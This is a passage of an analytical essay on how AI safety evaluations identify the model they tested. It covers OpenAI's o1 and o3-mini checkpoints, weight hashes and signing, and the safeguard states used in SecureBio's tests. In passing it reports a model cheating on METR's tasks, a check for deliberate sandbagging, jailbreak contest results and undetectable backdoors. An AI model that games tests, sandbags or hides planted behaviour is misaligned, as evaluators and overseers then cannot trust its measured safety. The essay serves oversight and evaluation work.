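| External red teaming | "Various snapshots", from October to early December | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| METR's tests, which the card lists under external red teaming | "An earlier checkpoint" | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Preparedness tests | A "near-final" model | o1-near-final-checkpoint |

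The refusal, hallucination and hacking scores are identical in the two versions of the card, but the new labels identify which checkpoint produced them. They show that Mowshowitz was right that the Preparedness tests used the wrong checkpoint, but wrong about the refusal tests. On a set of difficult requests that the model should refuse, o1 scored 0.92 and o1-preview 0.934, where 1 means no unsafe answers. Mowshowitz attributed the lack of improvement to the wrong checkpoint. According to OpenAI's list, the release version earned that 0.92, so the released o1 was no better than o1-preview on this test, which readers could not have known from the December 5 card.

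The new section is partly inconsistent with the rest of the card. OpenAI says the tests of the model's written reasoning used the release version, but one of the main tests, a search for deception in about 100,000 conversations, used answers from o1-preview. OpenAI reports the result as 0.17% of "o1's responses". The section also lists a single checkpoint for external red teaming, while the older text, which OpenAI kept, describes several snapshots over about two months. Sample transcripts from Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for scheming in AI systems, call the model "o1-redteam", which matches neither checkpoint on the list.

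By the time OpenAI added the section naming the checkpoints, including the version it had tested for refusals, it had also launched an improved o1, on December 17. According to a footnote, the card doesn't cover the improved model.

The web version is still dated December 5, although its reference list includes a paper that OpenAI consulted on December 21, so that date doesn't show when the text changed, either. Readers can date the most important change only from the footnote about December 19.

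### OpenAI's argument for reusing the earlier results

In the new section OpenAI also explains why it did not think the Preparedness tests needed repeating. The explanation takes two sentences, and the argument in it seems to be this:

- The release version has the same base model as the near-final checkpoint.
- Later training made only incremental improvements, such as better format following and instruction following.
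- Improvements like these don't change the risk that the tests measure.
- So the earlier results apply to the release version.

OpenAI doesn't spell out the claim about risk, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The two checkpoints plausibly share a base model, but they could still differ greatly in what they can do. Pretraining produces the base model, and the o1 models get their distinctive ability to reason from later reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI tested "pre-mitigation" versions of o1 that were trained differently after pretraining and lacked the extra safety training. A shared base does rule out some large changes, such as new pretraining data on virology.

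It is harder to judge whether the later training was incremental. The word describes how much the developer did, or meant to do, and a small amount of training can have large effects. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, but had to withdraw it within days. Running the same tests on both o1 checkpoints would have measured how much they differed, but OpenAI's list assigns each group of tests to only one of them.

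The claim about risk is the weakest part, and the card contains the best evidence against it. OpenAI says o1 scored lower than o1-preview on hacking largely because of o1-preview's "better instruction-following". OpenAI also says instruction following is one of two things it improved between the near-final checkpoint and the release. If both statements are correct, the released o1 should score higher on the hacking test than the card reports.

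METR's results support the same conclusion. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model didn't use its tools correctly. METR also had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on. A checkpoint that was better at following formats would plausibly have had fewer of these failures and so looked more capable.

OpenAI's ratings may still be right, because a rating is much coarser than a score and an old result can support it even if the score has changed. Let s be the score of the earlier checkpoint, d the largest increase that later training could plausibly have caused, and T the score at which the rating would change. The old rating carries over if s + d < T. OpenAI published s for many tests. It leaves T to the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that sets the ratings. It gives no estimate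 of d, although the argument depends on d being small.

d was probably small enough for the decision to release o1. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low for hacking despite its higher scores, and even a rise to Medium would not have blocked the release. A rise in the weapons rating, from Medium to High, would have blocked it. But OpenAI argues that the models don't enable novices to make biological weapons because this takes hands-on laboratory skills, which a model can't replace, and better formatting would hardly change that.

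Mowshowitz didn't expect a High rating either, but wouldn't have been surprised by Medium ratings in more areas. Mowshowitz was more worried about precedent, because the same combination of an old checkpoint and half-hearted testing could lead a company to rate a future model Medium when it was High.

### How o3-mini's card handled the same problem

Eight weeks later, on January 31, 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. From the start, the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) had a section on the scope of testing, which again names a near-final checkpoint and a launched one. This time nearly all the tests, including most of the Preparedness tests, used the launched checkpoint. The exceptions were external red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants or judges.

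The exceptions are all tests that need people, which is probably why they weren't run on the released model. A company can repeat an automated test overnight, but it can less easily reassemble a group of red teamers. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, gave its contestants access to the near-final checkpoint on January 4, almost four weeks before the release. If OpenAI had required the final checkpoint for that contest, it would have had to delay the release or publish the card without the result.

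OpenAI also labelled the exceptions where it reported them. For example, it named the checkpoint in the paragraph just above Gray Swan's result, in which 3.6% of attacks succeeded on average. OpenAI claimed slightly less for o3-mini than it had for o1. It had called the o1 results "applicable" to the later version, whereas for o3-mini it judged that the risk recommendations based on the earlier tests "remain valid". The second claim is easier to defend because a recommendation can remain valid even if the underlying score has changed. OpenAI still published no estimate of how much the later training might have changed the scores.

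The comparison columns are less clear. OpenAI says the figures for live models such as GPT-4o come from their latest versions. But o1's scores for following instructions in the right order of priority match those in the December card to two decimal places, even though OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on December 17. OpenAI most likely copied the scores. If so, that table compares a superseded version of o1 with the latest version of GPT-4o.

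Outside evaluators continued to receive early checkpoints. METR's first results on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, came from an earlier checkpoint that METR had access to for about a week before the launch.

### Which way an old checkpoint misleads

Testing an early checkpoint for dangerous capabilities is more likely to understate the released model's danger than to overstate it. Developers train a model further to make it more useful, and a model that handles tools and instructions better will usually be better at harmful tasks too. Capability tests already tend to understate what a model can do, because evaluators rarely find the best prompts and software in the time they have. OpenAI calls its Preparedness results a lower bound for this reason, but Mowshowitz objects that judging whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. Using an early checkpoint lowers the lower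 bound further, which makes it less informative.

Safeguard tests on an earlier checkpoint can understate or overstate how often the released model refuses harmful requests. Later safety training can strengthen refusals, training for helpfulness can weaken them, and a single update can do both, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-4o for the o1 system card in December and the o3-mini system card in January. Between the two, OpenAI had trained the model to prioritize operator instructions over user instructions.

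| Test of GPT-4o (higher is better) | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor keeps an answer secret, as the system message instructs | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| The model avoids a forbidden phrase when a user tries to extract it | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| The model avoids a forbidden phrase when a developer's message tries to extract it | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| The model protects a password from a developer's message | 0.69 | 0.66 |

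The tutor's score almost doubled, while the model got somewhat worse at withholding a forbidden phrase from a developer. The smaller differences may be noise, and OpenAI may have made other changes to GPT-4o in those weeks. Still, an evaluator who used the December results for the January model would have underestimated its score on the tutor test and overestimated its ability to withhold the phrase from a developer, and could not have detected either error from the model's name.

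OpenAI used the older checkpoint of o1 for the tests in which doing so was most likely to understate the released model's risk. It ran the refusal tests, which are easy to repeat, on the release version. Gray Swan's jailbreaking contest, which tested safeguards, used the older checkpoint. Attackers got harmful text from o1 in 6% of attempts, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once an attacker had got past its refusals. It is unknown whether the release version was more or less resistant.

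Capability results from an earlier checkpoint can also be too high for the released model, as OpenAI's o3 showed. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That month, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a test of abstract reasoning, reported that the preview scored 75.7% on its test, or 87.5% with far more computation. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the released o3, which came out in April 2025, as a reasoning model with full use of tools. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, found that the released model scored about 10% on those problems. ARC Prize measured 53% on its own test at the medium reasoning setting and reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview.

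Not all of the difference is due to the checkpoint. OpenAI had probably allowed the preview more computation on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI used a different selection of problems. Still, later versions are not always more capable, and o3 is an example. A company may tune the product for cost and speed and give up some of the performance it demonstrated earlier.

In the same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, then tested the released version, which ranked about 32nd. LMArena could do this because Meta had published the weights, but nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated the o1 tests on "o1-near-final-checkpoint", which was never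 on sale.

### Testing many snapshots and releasing one that passes

A safety report can also mislead when the tested checkpoint is the released model. If a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots during training, uses the results to steer the training, and releases a snapshot once it passes, then the released model was bound to pass. Its result may be weak evidence that the model is safe, even though the result is correct and comes from the released model. Critics raised this objection to Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models in 2025.

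If a test catches an unsafe snapshot nine times out of ten, one unsafe snapshot has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten unsafe snapshots and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real figure would be lower because snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so their results aren't independent. But the calculation assumes that the developer doesn't learn from the failures. A developer who trains the model on whatever it failed may teach it to handle those cases without changing the underlying tendency.

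Anthropic researchers who had worked on the card replied that this didn't describe their process very well. They had relied more on open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour than on a fixed set of tests, and they had not optimised hard against the results. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a developer can also keep training until its best red teamers stop finding anything. A stronger answer is to hold back some tests until training is over. Even then, if the model fails, the developer will presumably fix it and test it again, and after that the held-back test is guiding training too.

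OpenAI's November 2026 models are a mild example. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among OpenAI's own highlights that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing them resist jailbreaks less well. The adjustment was reasonable, but a jailbreak test that prompted it is a less independent check on the adjusted model, so a new set of attacks would be more informative.

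Testing several snapshots can also reveal changes in the model's behaviour that testing only the last one would miss. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic describes a check for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one. Another Claude model graded them for signs of sandbagging, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit case. They also looked by hand at tests where the score had dropped a lot from earlier to later checkpoints.

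A sudden drop in scores between snapshots could mean that the model had learned to hide an ability, which a test of the final snapshot alone would probably miss. Comparing snapshots would also show how much scores change late in training, an estimate that OpenAI's argument about o1 lacked.

### How evaluators identified checkpoints in 2026

Two outside evaluators tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026, and both described what they tested more precisely than anyone did for o1 on its release day. METR reports that OpenAI gave it access to "the final checkpoint" and to a version without trained refusals. According to a footnote in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio saw several checkpoints and presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a version of it without refusals.

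As far as anyone can tell, METR had the right checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not firmly estimate how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The effect of a few weeks of extra training would probably have been hard to see next to that range.

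SecureBio also split its tests around the release, measuring capability beforehand with OpenAI's biological content filters off and testing the safeguards afterward. The released system answered 99% of harmless biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best systems. Earlier results can overstate or understate the safeguards in the released product, so it makes sense to test the product itself.

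For its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9 with the filters off. The newer checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 did with its filters on. SecureBio rightly declined to draw a conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once deployed.

SecureBio labeled those two checkpoints "Pre-Release Checkpoint 1" and "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2". The labels distinguish the checkpoints from each other but don't connect either one to the GPT-5.5 that customers later used. In April, Checkpoint 2 scored 53.2% on SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge. In the later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 68% on the same test, SecureBio puts that model about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, about six points higher than Checkpoint 2. The released model may have been better than the checkpoint,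 or SecureBio may have used different software or counted refusals differently. The two published figures aren't enough to tell which.

Developers have also improved their own documents. OpenAI's o1 card did not cover the model's December 2024 update, but when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, it published a separate card for the update, with new sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment. The GPT-6.2 card begins with a change log, where OpenAI can record the kind of revision that it noted only in a footnote for o1.

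Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model as an agent without the additional protections it applies in production, and that it used a helpful-only variant for the test on covert influence campaigns. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared. Because the card discloses that these tests omitted the extra protections, a customer can infer that the production service may block more of these requests.

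Evaluators also disclose more about their independence. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days through Anthropic's API and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

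Outside evaluators still have to take the developer's word that the checkpoint they tested was the one released. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's servers, so it was presumably repeating what OpenAI told it when it wrote "the final checkpoint". SecureBio's "stated to be" is better wording because it shows readers that the claim came from somebody else. "Representative" is vaguer, since a representative launch candidate could be the exact checkpoint OpenAI meant to release or one very similar to it. Readers can't tell from these two phrases whether METR and SecureBio tested the same weights.

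A checkpoint also stays "final" only briefly. METR tested the final checkpoint for the original release of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the August 6 update, a ChatGPT user who looked up METR's report would have been reading about the previous version.

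## Weight hashes and what they fix

If METR and SecureBio had each published a weight hash with their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could have compared the hashes to see whether both had tested the same weights. Hashing the weights takes little compute and doesn't disclose them. But customers use a service, and a hash only identifies files, so its usefulness depends on who computed it and from which files.

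### What a cryptographic hash guarantees

A cryptographic hash function computes a string of fixed length from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. If one bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change, so the hashes of two nearly identical files look unrelated.

There are far more possible files than SHA-256 hashes, so some different files must share a hash. SHA-256 is useful because nobody can feasibly find such files. An attacker who wanted to replace Model X's weights with different weights that have the same hash would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files.

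A dishonest developer would have an easier task because it can choose both files. It could search for a safe model and a dangerous one with the same hash, give the evaluator the safe one and serve the other. The search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten billion years at a billion trillion attempts a second. Researchers have already produced pairs of files with the same hash using older functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. An attestation should therefore name the hash function, so that readers can discount the hash if someone later breaks the function.

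A hash identifies a model, but as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, a model's identity doesn't establish its trustworthiness. Even people who have the weights have no generally effective way to detect a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that someone planted during training.

### Hashing a model stored in many files

Suppose Model X has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, for a total of 2 terabytes. A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would take about 17 minutes to hash them all.

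A tree of hashes, often called a Merkle tree, lets many processors share this work:

1. The developer divides the 2 terabytes into 1,024 chunks of just under 2 gigabytes and hashes each chunk.
2. It joins the 1,024 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512.
3. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, after ten rounds. This is the root hash.

With 32 processors the job takes about half a minute, if the storage can deliver 64 gigabytes a second. The pairing takes almost no time because each pair is only 64 bytes long.

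If one bit changes in chunk 700, that chunk's hash changes, and so does every hash from there up to the root. The tree also lets a checker verify one chunk without the others. The developer hands over the chunk and the ten neighbouring hashes (320 bytes in total) along its path to the root, and the checker recomputes the path.

Simpler arrangements work too. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a single manifest that lists every file's hash. Files signed separately could become inconsistent with one another. The developer can also compute a root hash over the manifest, so other documents can refer to the whole model by one string. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme that hashes chunks in parallel and then hashes the joined list of results, so the final hash depends on every chunk and their order.

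*Sentry* (2025) describes a system that builds the tree from a model's layers while they are in GPU memory. The system returns a hash for each layer and one for the whole model. An evaluator could use the layer hashes to see that an update had changed only the last few layers, but not what effect the change had.

The root hash also depends on how the files are divided. Cutting the same 2 terabytes into 2,048 chunks would give a different root. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash. With this kind of manifest, renaming a file could also change the root. Two honest people can therefore get different root hashes from identical weights unless they follow the same written procedure.

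### Conversion, quantisation, adapters and tokenizers

The same model can have different file hashes. A developer can save the same weights in either of two common file formats, pickle and safetensors. The bytes differ, so the hashes differ, but the model computes the same answers. Hashing the weights layer by layer in memory, as Sentry does, should avoid this mismatch, provided everyone agrees on the order of the layers and the precision of the weights.

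The opposite problem is worse for a safety claim. A company can keep the hashed original unchanged and serve something else made from it. One way is quantisation, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink Model X from 2 terabytes to about 500 gigabytes and leave each stored weight with only 16 possible values. The rounding often changes behaviour only a little, but an evaluator can't assume that a particular test score will stay the same. The quantised file has its own hash, which looks unrelated to the original's, and different rounding methods produce different files from the same source.

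An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model. In LoRA, a common method, the developer leaves a layer's grid of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it has 100 million numbers, while B (10,000 by 16) and A (16 by 10,000) together have 320,000. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights, the file and its hash change. If the serving software loads the adapter separately, the original file still matches its hash, even though the adapter can change every weight the layer effectively uses. A developer could train such an adapter for almost any purpose, including to weaken refusals.

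The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. With a different tokenizer, the same weights receive different numbers for the same sentence. A complete swap would probably produce nonsense, which somebody would notice, but a small change in how the tokenizer treats rare words or special markers could easily go unnoticed.

| What the company does | Do the weight files still match the original hash? | Can behaviour change? |
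|---|---|---|
| Converts the file format | No | Only through a bug |
| Quantises the weights and saves them | No | Yes, often slightly |
| Quantises the weights as the server loads them | Yes | Yes, often slightly |
| Merges an adapter into the weights | No | Yes, possibly a lot |
| Loads an adapter alongside the weights | Yes | Yes, possibly a lot |
| Changes the tokenizer | Yes, if the hash covers only weights | Yes, possibly a lot |

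### Which form of the weights to hash

The most useful hash for the hospital group covers the served form, which is the set of files that the servers load after any conversion, merging and quantisation, together with the tokenizer, configuration files and any separate adapter. If the group's requests go to a 4-bit version of Model X, the hash of the 16-bit original identifies a model that the group will never use. The original's hash is still worth recording because a developer may make several served forms for different machines, and that hash identifies their common source. Some serving software quantises weights as it loads them, so the record also needs the loading settings.

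CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. It also recommends a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes or quantises the model, and a signature check just before the software loads the files into memory. A developer who followed this advice would have a hash for each stage, but the hashes alone wouldn't show that one file came from another.

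Someone who holds the original can establish that link by repeating the conversion and checking that the result's hash matches the served file's. This works only if the conversion produces identical bits each time. For people who can't have the original, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the fine-tuning or quantisation inside a protected area of a processor. The system hashes the input and output models, and the hardware signs both hashes along with a record of the operation. In the paper's prototype, this added less than 11% overhead to common operations. A regulator who trusts the hardware could then trace a served model back to a tested one without seeing either.

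Such a record shows that the served form was derived from the original, but the two can still behave differently. An evaluator would therefore have to test the served form from the start, or test the original and then repeat at least some of the tests on the served form.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes an evaluation attestation that contains a hash of the private weights, H(W), and a cryptographic proof that those weights produced the reported results. Making the proof involves converting the model to a standard format and quantising some of its values. If a user later challenges an answer, the provider only has to reproduce it within accuracy bounds that allow for the quantisation. The hash therefore presumably identifies the converted model, which may not be bit-for-bit identical to the version the provider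 normally runs.

### Secrecy and salted commitments

Nobody can reconstruct the weights from their hash. The only practical method is to guess the file, hash the guess and compare the two hashes, and nobody can guess 2 terabytes of numbers. Guessing works if there are only a few candidates. If a company passed off an unmodified open-weight model as its own and published the hash, anyone could download the likely models, hash them the same way and find the match. A buyer of stolen weights could also use a published hash to check that they were genuine.

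Published hashes also let readers see which products share a model and how often the weights change. For example, matching hashes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would confirm that the two have the same weights. A developer might prefer to keep both kinds of information private.

A plain hash gives much less protection to a system prompt. Many prompts are short and follow familiar patterns, and one graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second. An attacker who knows roughly how a company writes its prompts can therefore try a great many variations. A classifier's threshold is even easier to guess. If it is a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, there are only 101 possibilities.

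The remedy is to add a random value, called a salt, before hashing. The developer publishes the commitment

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the secret item, r is a salt of 256 random bits, and ‖ means that one follows the other. The developer keeps r and m. To open the commitment later, it gives both to a verifier, who computes H(r ‖ m) and checks that the result equals c.

Until then, an attacker who guesses the prompt can't confirm it without also guessing the salt. The developer can't switch to a different prompt, because it would need another prompt and salt with the same hash. The rules have to fix the salt's length in advance, or a developer could present the last few characters of the salt as part of the prompt. The developer also has to keep the salt safe, since nobody can open the commitment without it.

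Salting a commitment to the weights can also hide whether two products share a model. If the developer uses a fresh salt for each product, commitments to identical weights look unrelated. Readers then cannot tell when two attestations concern the same weights, although the developer can open both commitments privately for a regulator. If the developer salts each entry in a hash tree separately, it can open the entry for the tokenizer and keep the one for the system prompt closed.

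A developer could still cheat by committing to several checkpoints and later revealing whichever one suited it. The evaluator can prevent this by asking for a single commitment before the test begins and including that commitment in the attestation.

### Who computed the hash

Suppose the evaluator of Model X adds a root hash to its signed sentence. The hospital group sees 64 characters and can't tell from them how the evaluator got the hash.

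If the evaluator held the weight files, hashed them and ran the test on its own machines, the hash identifies the weights that produced the score, and the reader has to trust only the evaluator. This is straightforward for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights.

Alternatively, the evaluator may have watched the developer compute the hash. The developer controls the machine, so the program could print a string prepared in advance, or the folder could contain files other than those used to answer the test questions. The evaluator can make this harder by supplying the hashing program, watching the servers load the hashed folder, and sending its questions only to those servers. The developer could still rig the machine, but that would take a fairly elaborate deception, probably involving several employees.

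In the easiest arrangement, the evaluator copies a string the developer supplied. The attestation then shows only what the developer told the evaluator, much like SecureBio's phrase "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". The string could be the hash of any file.

A copied hash is still better than a description such as "representative", which a developer could defend much more easily. If a court or regulator later obtains the tested files and they don't match the hash, the developer's statement was false. But a copied hash deters lying only if the developer kept those files and thinks somebody may inspect them.

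The attestation therefore needs to state how the evaluator obtained the hash. In CoSAI's standard wording, every claim ends with "as attested by identity A", so the evaluator can vouch for the score and the developer for the hash. A reader can then decide how far to trust each.

Evaluators may sometimes need neither to hold the weights nor to trust the developer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which two outside organisations, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside protected processors. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. In such a setup the hardware could compute the hash, and evaluators would have to trust the maker of the processor instead of the developer.

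### Model signing, and the absence of hashes for closed models

Companies that let people download their models increasingly sign them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signing format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. The signature file lists each file in the model with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The list can include the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without altering it.

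A signature ties the hash to the identity of its signer. If an attacker replaces both a model and the hash published beside it, a customer who compares the two will see a match. But the attacker can't produce the publisher's signature without the publisher's key. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* therefore separates the signature check from the automatic check for files that don't match their expected hashes.

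Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the risk of leaked keys by avoiding long-lived ones. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training software proves its own or its developer's identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. Anyone can verify the signature after the certificate expires, and a company that monitors the log can spot an insider who signs an unauthorised model in its name.

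NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore. In its instructions, IBM tells users to check that they have downloaded the full weight files and haven't added or changed anything, and to exclude Git's metadata folder. So even for an ordinary download, someone has to decide which files count as the model.

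A customer of a closed model has no files to check against a signature. A published hash could still help, because evaluators, regulators and the developer could use it to refer to the same weights. As of late 2026, no frontier developer appears to publish hashes of its closed weights. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that frontier releases carry no such identity, and proposes that developers put a hash in the model ID of every version they deploy. Developers would also deposit a matching copy of the system in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are more dangerous than it. Outsiders could then check the old hash and the old test results.

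The most relevant published tool is FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026. It lets a provider commit to a model's weights and then prove that those weights produced a given answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and that a customer downloads 6.5 megabytes to use it. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, not on Claude. An ordinary hash of that model would take under seven minutes at two bytes per weight and 2 gigabytes per second.

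Apple may be a partial exception. It promises a public log of measurements of all the code on *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers that run its larger models for iPhones and Macs, but that promise may not cover the weights.

Some developers may have deposited hashes with a government institute or an auditor without telling the public. Computing time is unlikely to be stopping the others, since hashing a trillion weights takes minutes. They may instead be reluctant to reveal which products share a model and how often they change it, but salted commitments would hide both.

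## Safeguards on, safeguards off and helpful-only variants

A correct hash of Model X's served weights doesn't show whether the classifiers were running during the evaluation. If they were off, the evaluator may have received answers to questions that the service would have blocked. Evaluators test models in three main states, and the same score can mean different things depending on the state.

### Three states and the questions they answer

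| State | Trained refusals | Classifiers, filters and monitors | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | Present | On | What can a user get? |
| System-level safeguards off | Present | Off | What protection remains if the filters fail? |
| Helpful-only | Removed | Off | What can the model do? |

There is also a fourth combination, a helpful-only model behind working classifiers, which would show how much the classifiers catch on their own.

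The safeguards that apply to a model can differ between customers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists access controls for classifier exemptions among the model's protections, so some customers evidently have exemptions. Suppose the hospital group runs a virology laboratory and the developer of Model X exempts the group from the biology classifiers. A test with full production safeguards would then show what other customers can get, but the hospital group would need a result with the system-level safeguards off.

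Helpful-only results also matter outside the laboratory, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without any classifiers and could probably train the refusals away.

Safeguards can also be off for one subject and on for another. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio defines a railfree model as one with system-level guardrails disabled and no learned refusals. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio describes the railfree variant more narrowly, as lacking biological safeguards at either level. An evaluator measuring hacking ability couldn't assume that this variant would attempt every hacking task.

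### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in all three states, and tested one of those states twice. One of SecureBio's benchmarks measures whether a model working as an agent will help someone get past the safety screening of DNA orders.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Biological classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
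| Full production safeguards, three configurations | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

The first variant had almost no trained refusals on this benchmark, although OpenAI's earlier pre-release models had refused every request with their classifiers off. A week after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

A test of the production service alone would have missed all this. SecureBio reports that every variant with production safeguards refused the task throughout the assessment because the classifiers blocked the requests. An attestation based on those variants would have accurately given a refusal rate of 100% both before and after OpenAI's fix. But before the fix, a customer exempt from the classifiers would have had almost no protection against this kind of request.

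The result is also good evidence that the classifiers work. If the early production variant had the same weak refusals as the first variant in the table, the classifiers must have caught nearly every request by themselves, and SecureBio accidentally tested something close to the fourth combination.

The model had a refusal rate of 2.1%, but the remaining 97.9% includes both full cooperation and cases where it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and carried on. SecureBio accepts that this substitution can reduce the direct risk, but warns that the resulting help could still transfer to harmful inputs.

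The updated variant's 100% needs some caution as well, because SecureBio measured it on the same benchmark that had prompted the fix.

The variants differed far less in knowledge than in how often they refused. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding questions they refused. The baseline for human experts is 21.6%.

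Even this narrow spread could mislead someone comparing models. SecureBio puts the first variant, at about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, and the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra differ by about as much. Comparisons between model generations should therefore use the same safeguard state for both. Otherwise, the choice of variant could account for much of the apparent progress.

### How one checkpoint can have several refusal rates

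The variants' refusal rates are hard to square with SecureBio's statement that they all share one underlying checkpoint. Classifiers can't explain why three variants refused 2.1%, 100% and 0% of the same requests, because all three had the biological classifiers off. Something else must have differed, and there are at least four candidates:

- OpenAI trained separate copies of one checkpoint, some to refuse and one not to. The "underlying" checkpoint would then be a common ancestor, and the variants would have different weights.
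- OpenAI left the main weights alone and loaded a different adapter for each variant.
- The weights were identical, and an instruction that users don't see told the model how much to refuse.
- The serving software suppressed refusals by altering the model's activations as it ran.

The hidden instruction is plausible because GPT-6 Astra already refuses more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged. OpenAI also trained it to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. If GPT-6.2 Astra can also vary its refusals in this way, OpenAI could have raised the refusal rate from 2.1% to 100% without changing the weights. Mowshowitz lists an adjustment of refusal boundaries among OpenAI's highlights, which could equally have been a hidden instruction or more training, since a week is enough time for either.

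An instruction is a less likely explanation for the railfree variant. The ability that OpenAI describes makes the model refuse more, and a released model that stopped refusing altogether when given a certain instruction would be dangerous if an attacker discovered that instruction. Perhaps the two variants with classifiers off had the same weights and the railfree variant had different ones, but this is a guess.

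Whether a weight hash could show which variant SecureBio tested depends on how OpenAI made the variants. If OpenAI trained separate copies, each has its own hash, which would be enough to identify the one tested. If it used an instruction or a separate adapter, the main weight files have the same hash whether the model refuses everything or nothing, so the attestation would also have to identify the instruction or adapter. OpenAI could clarify this by stating whether the weight files were identical.

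SecureBio commits in its published principles to disclosing which configurations it could access for each evaluation, and it did so here. The disclosure showed that the safeguards differed, but not how OpenAI had made them differ.

### Safeguard states in other evaluations

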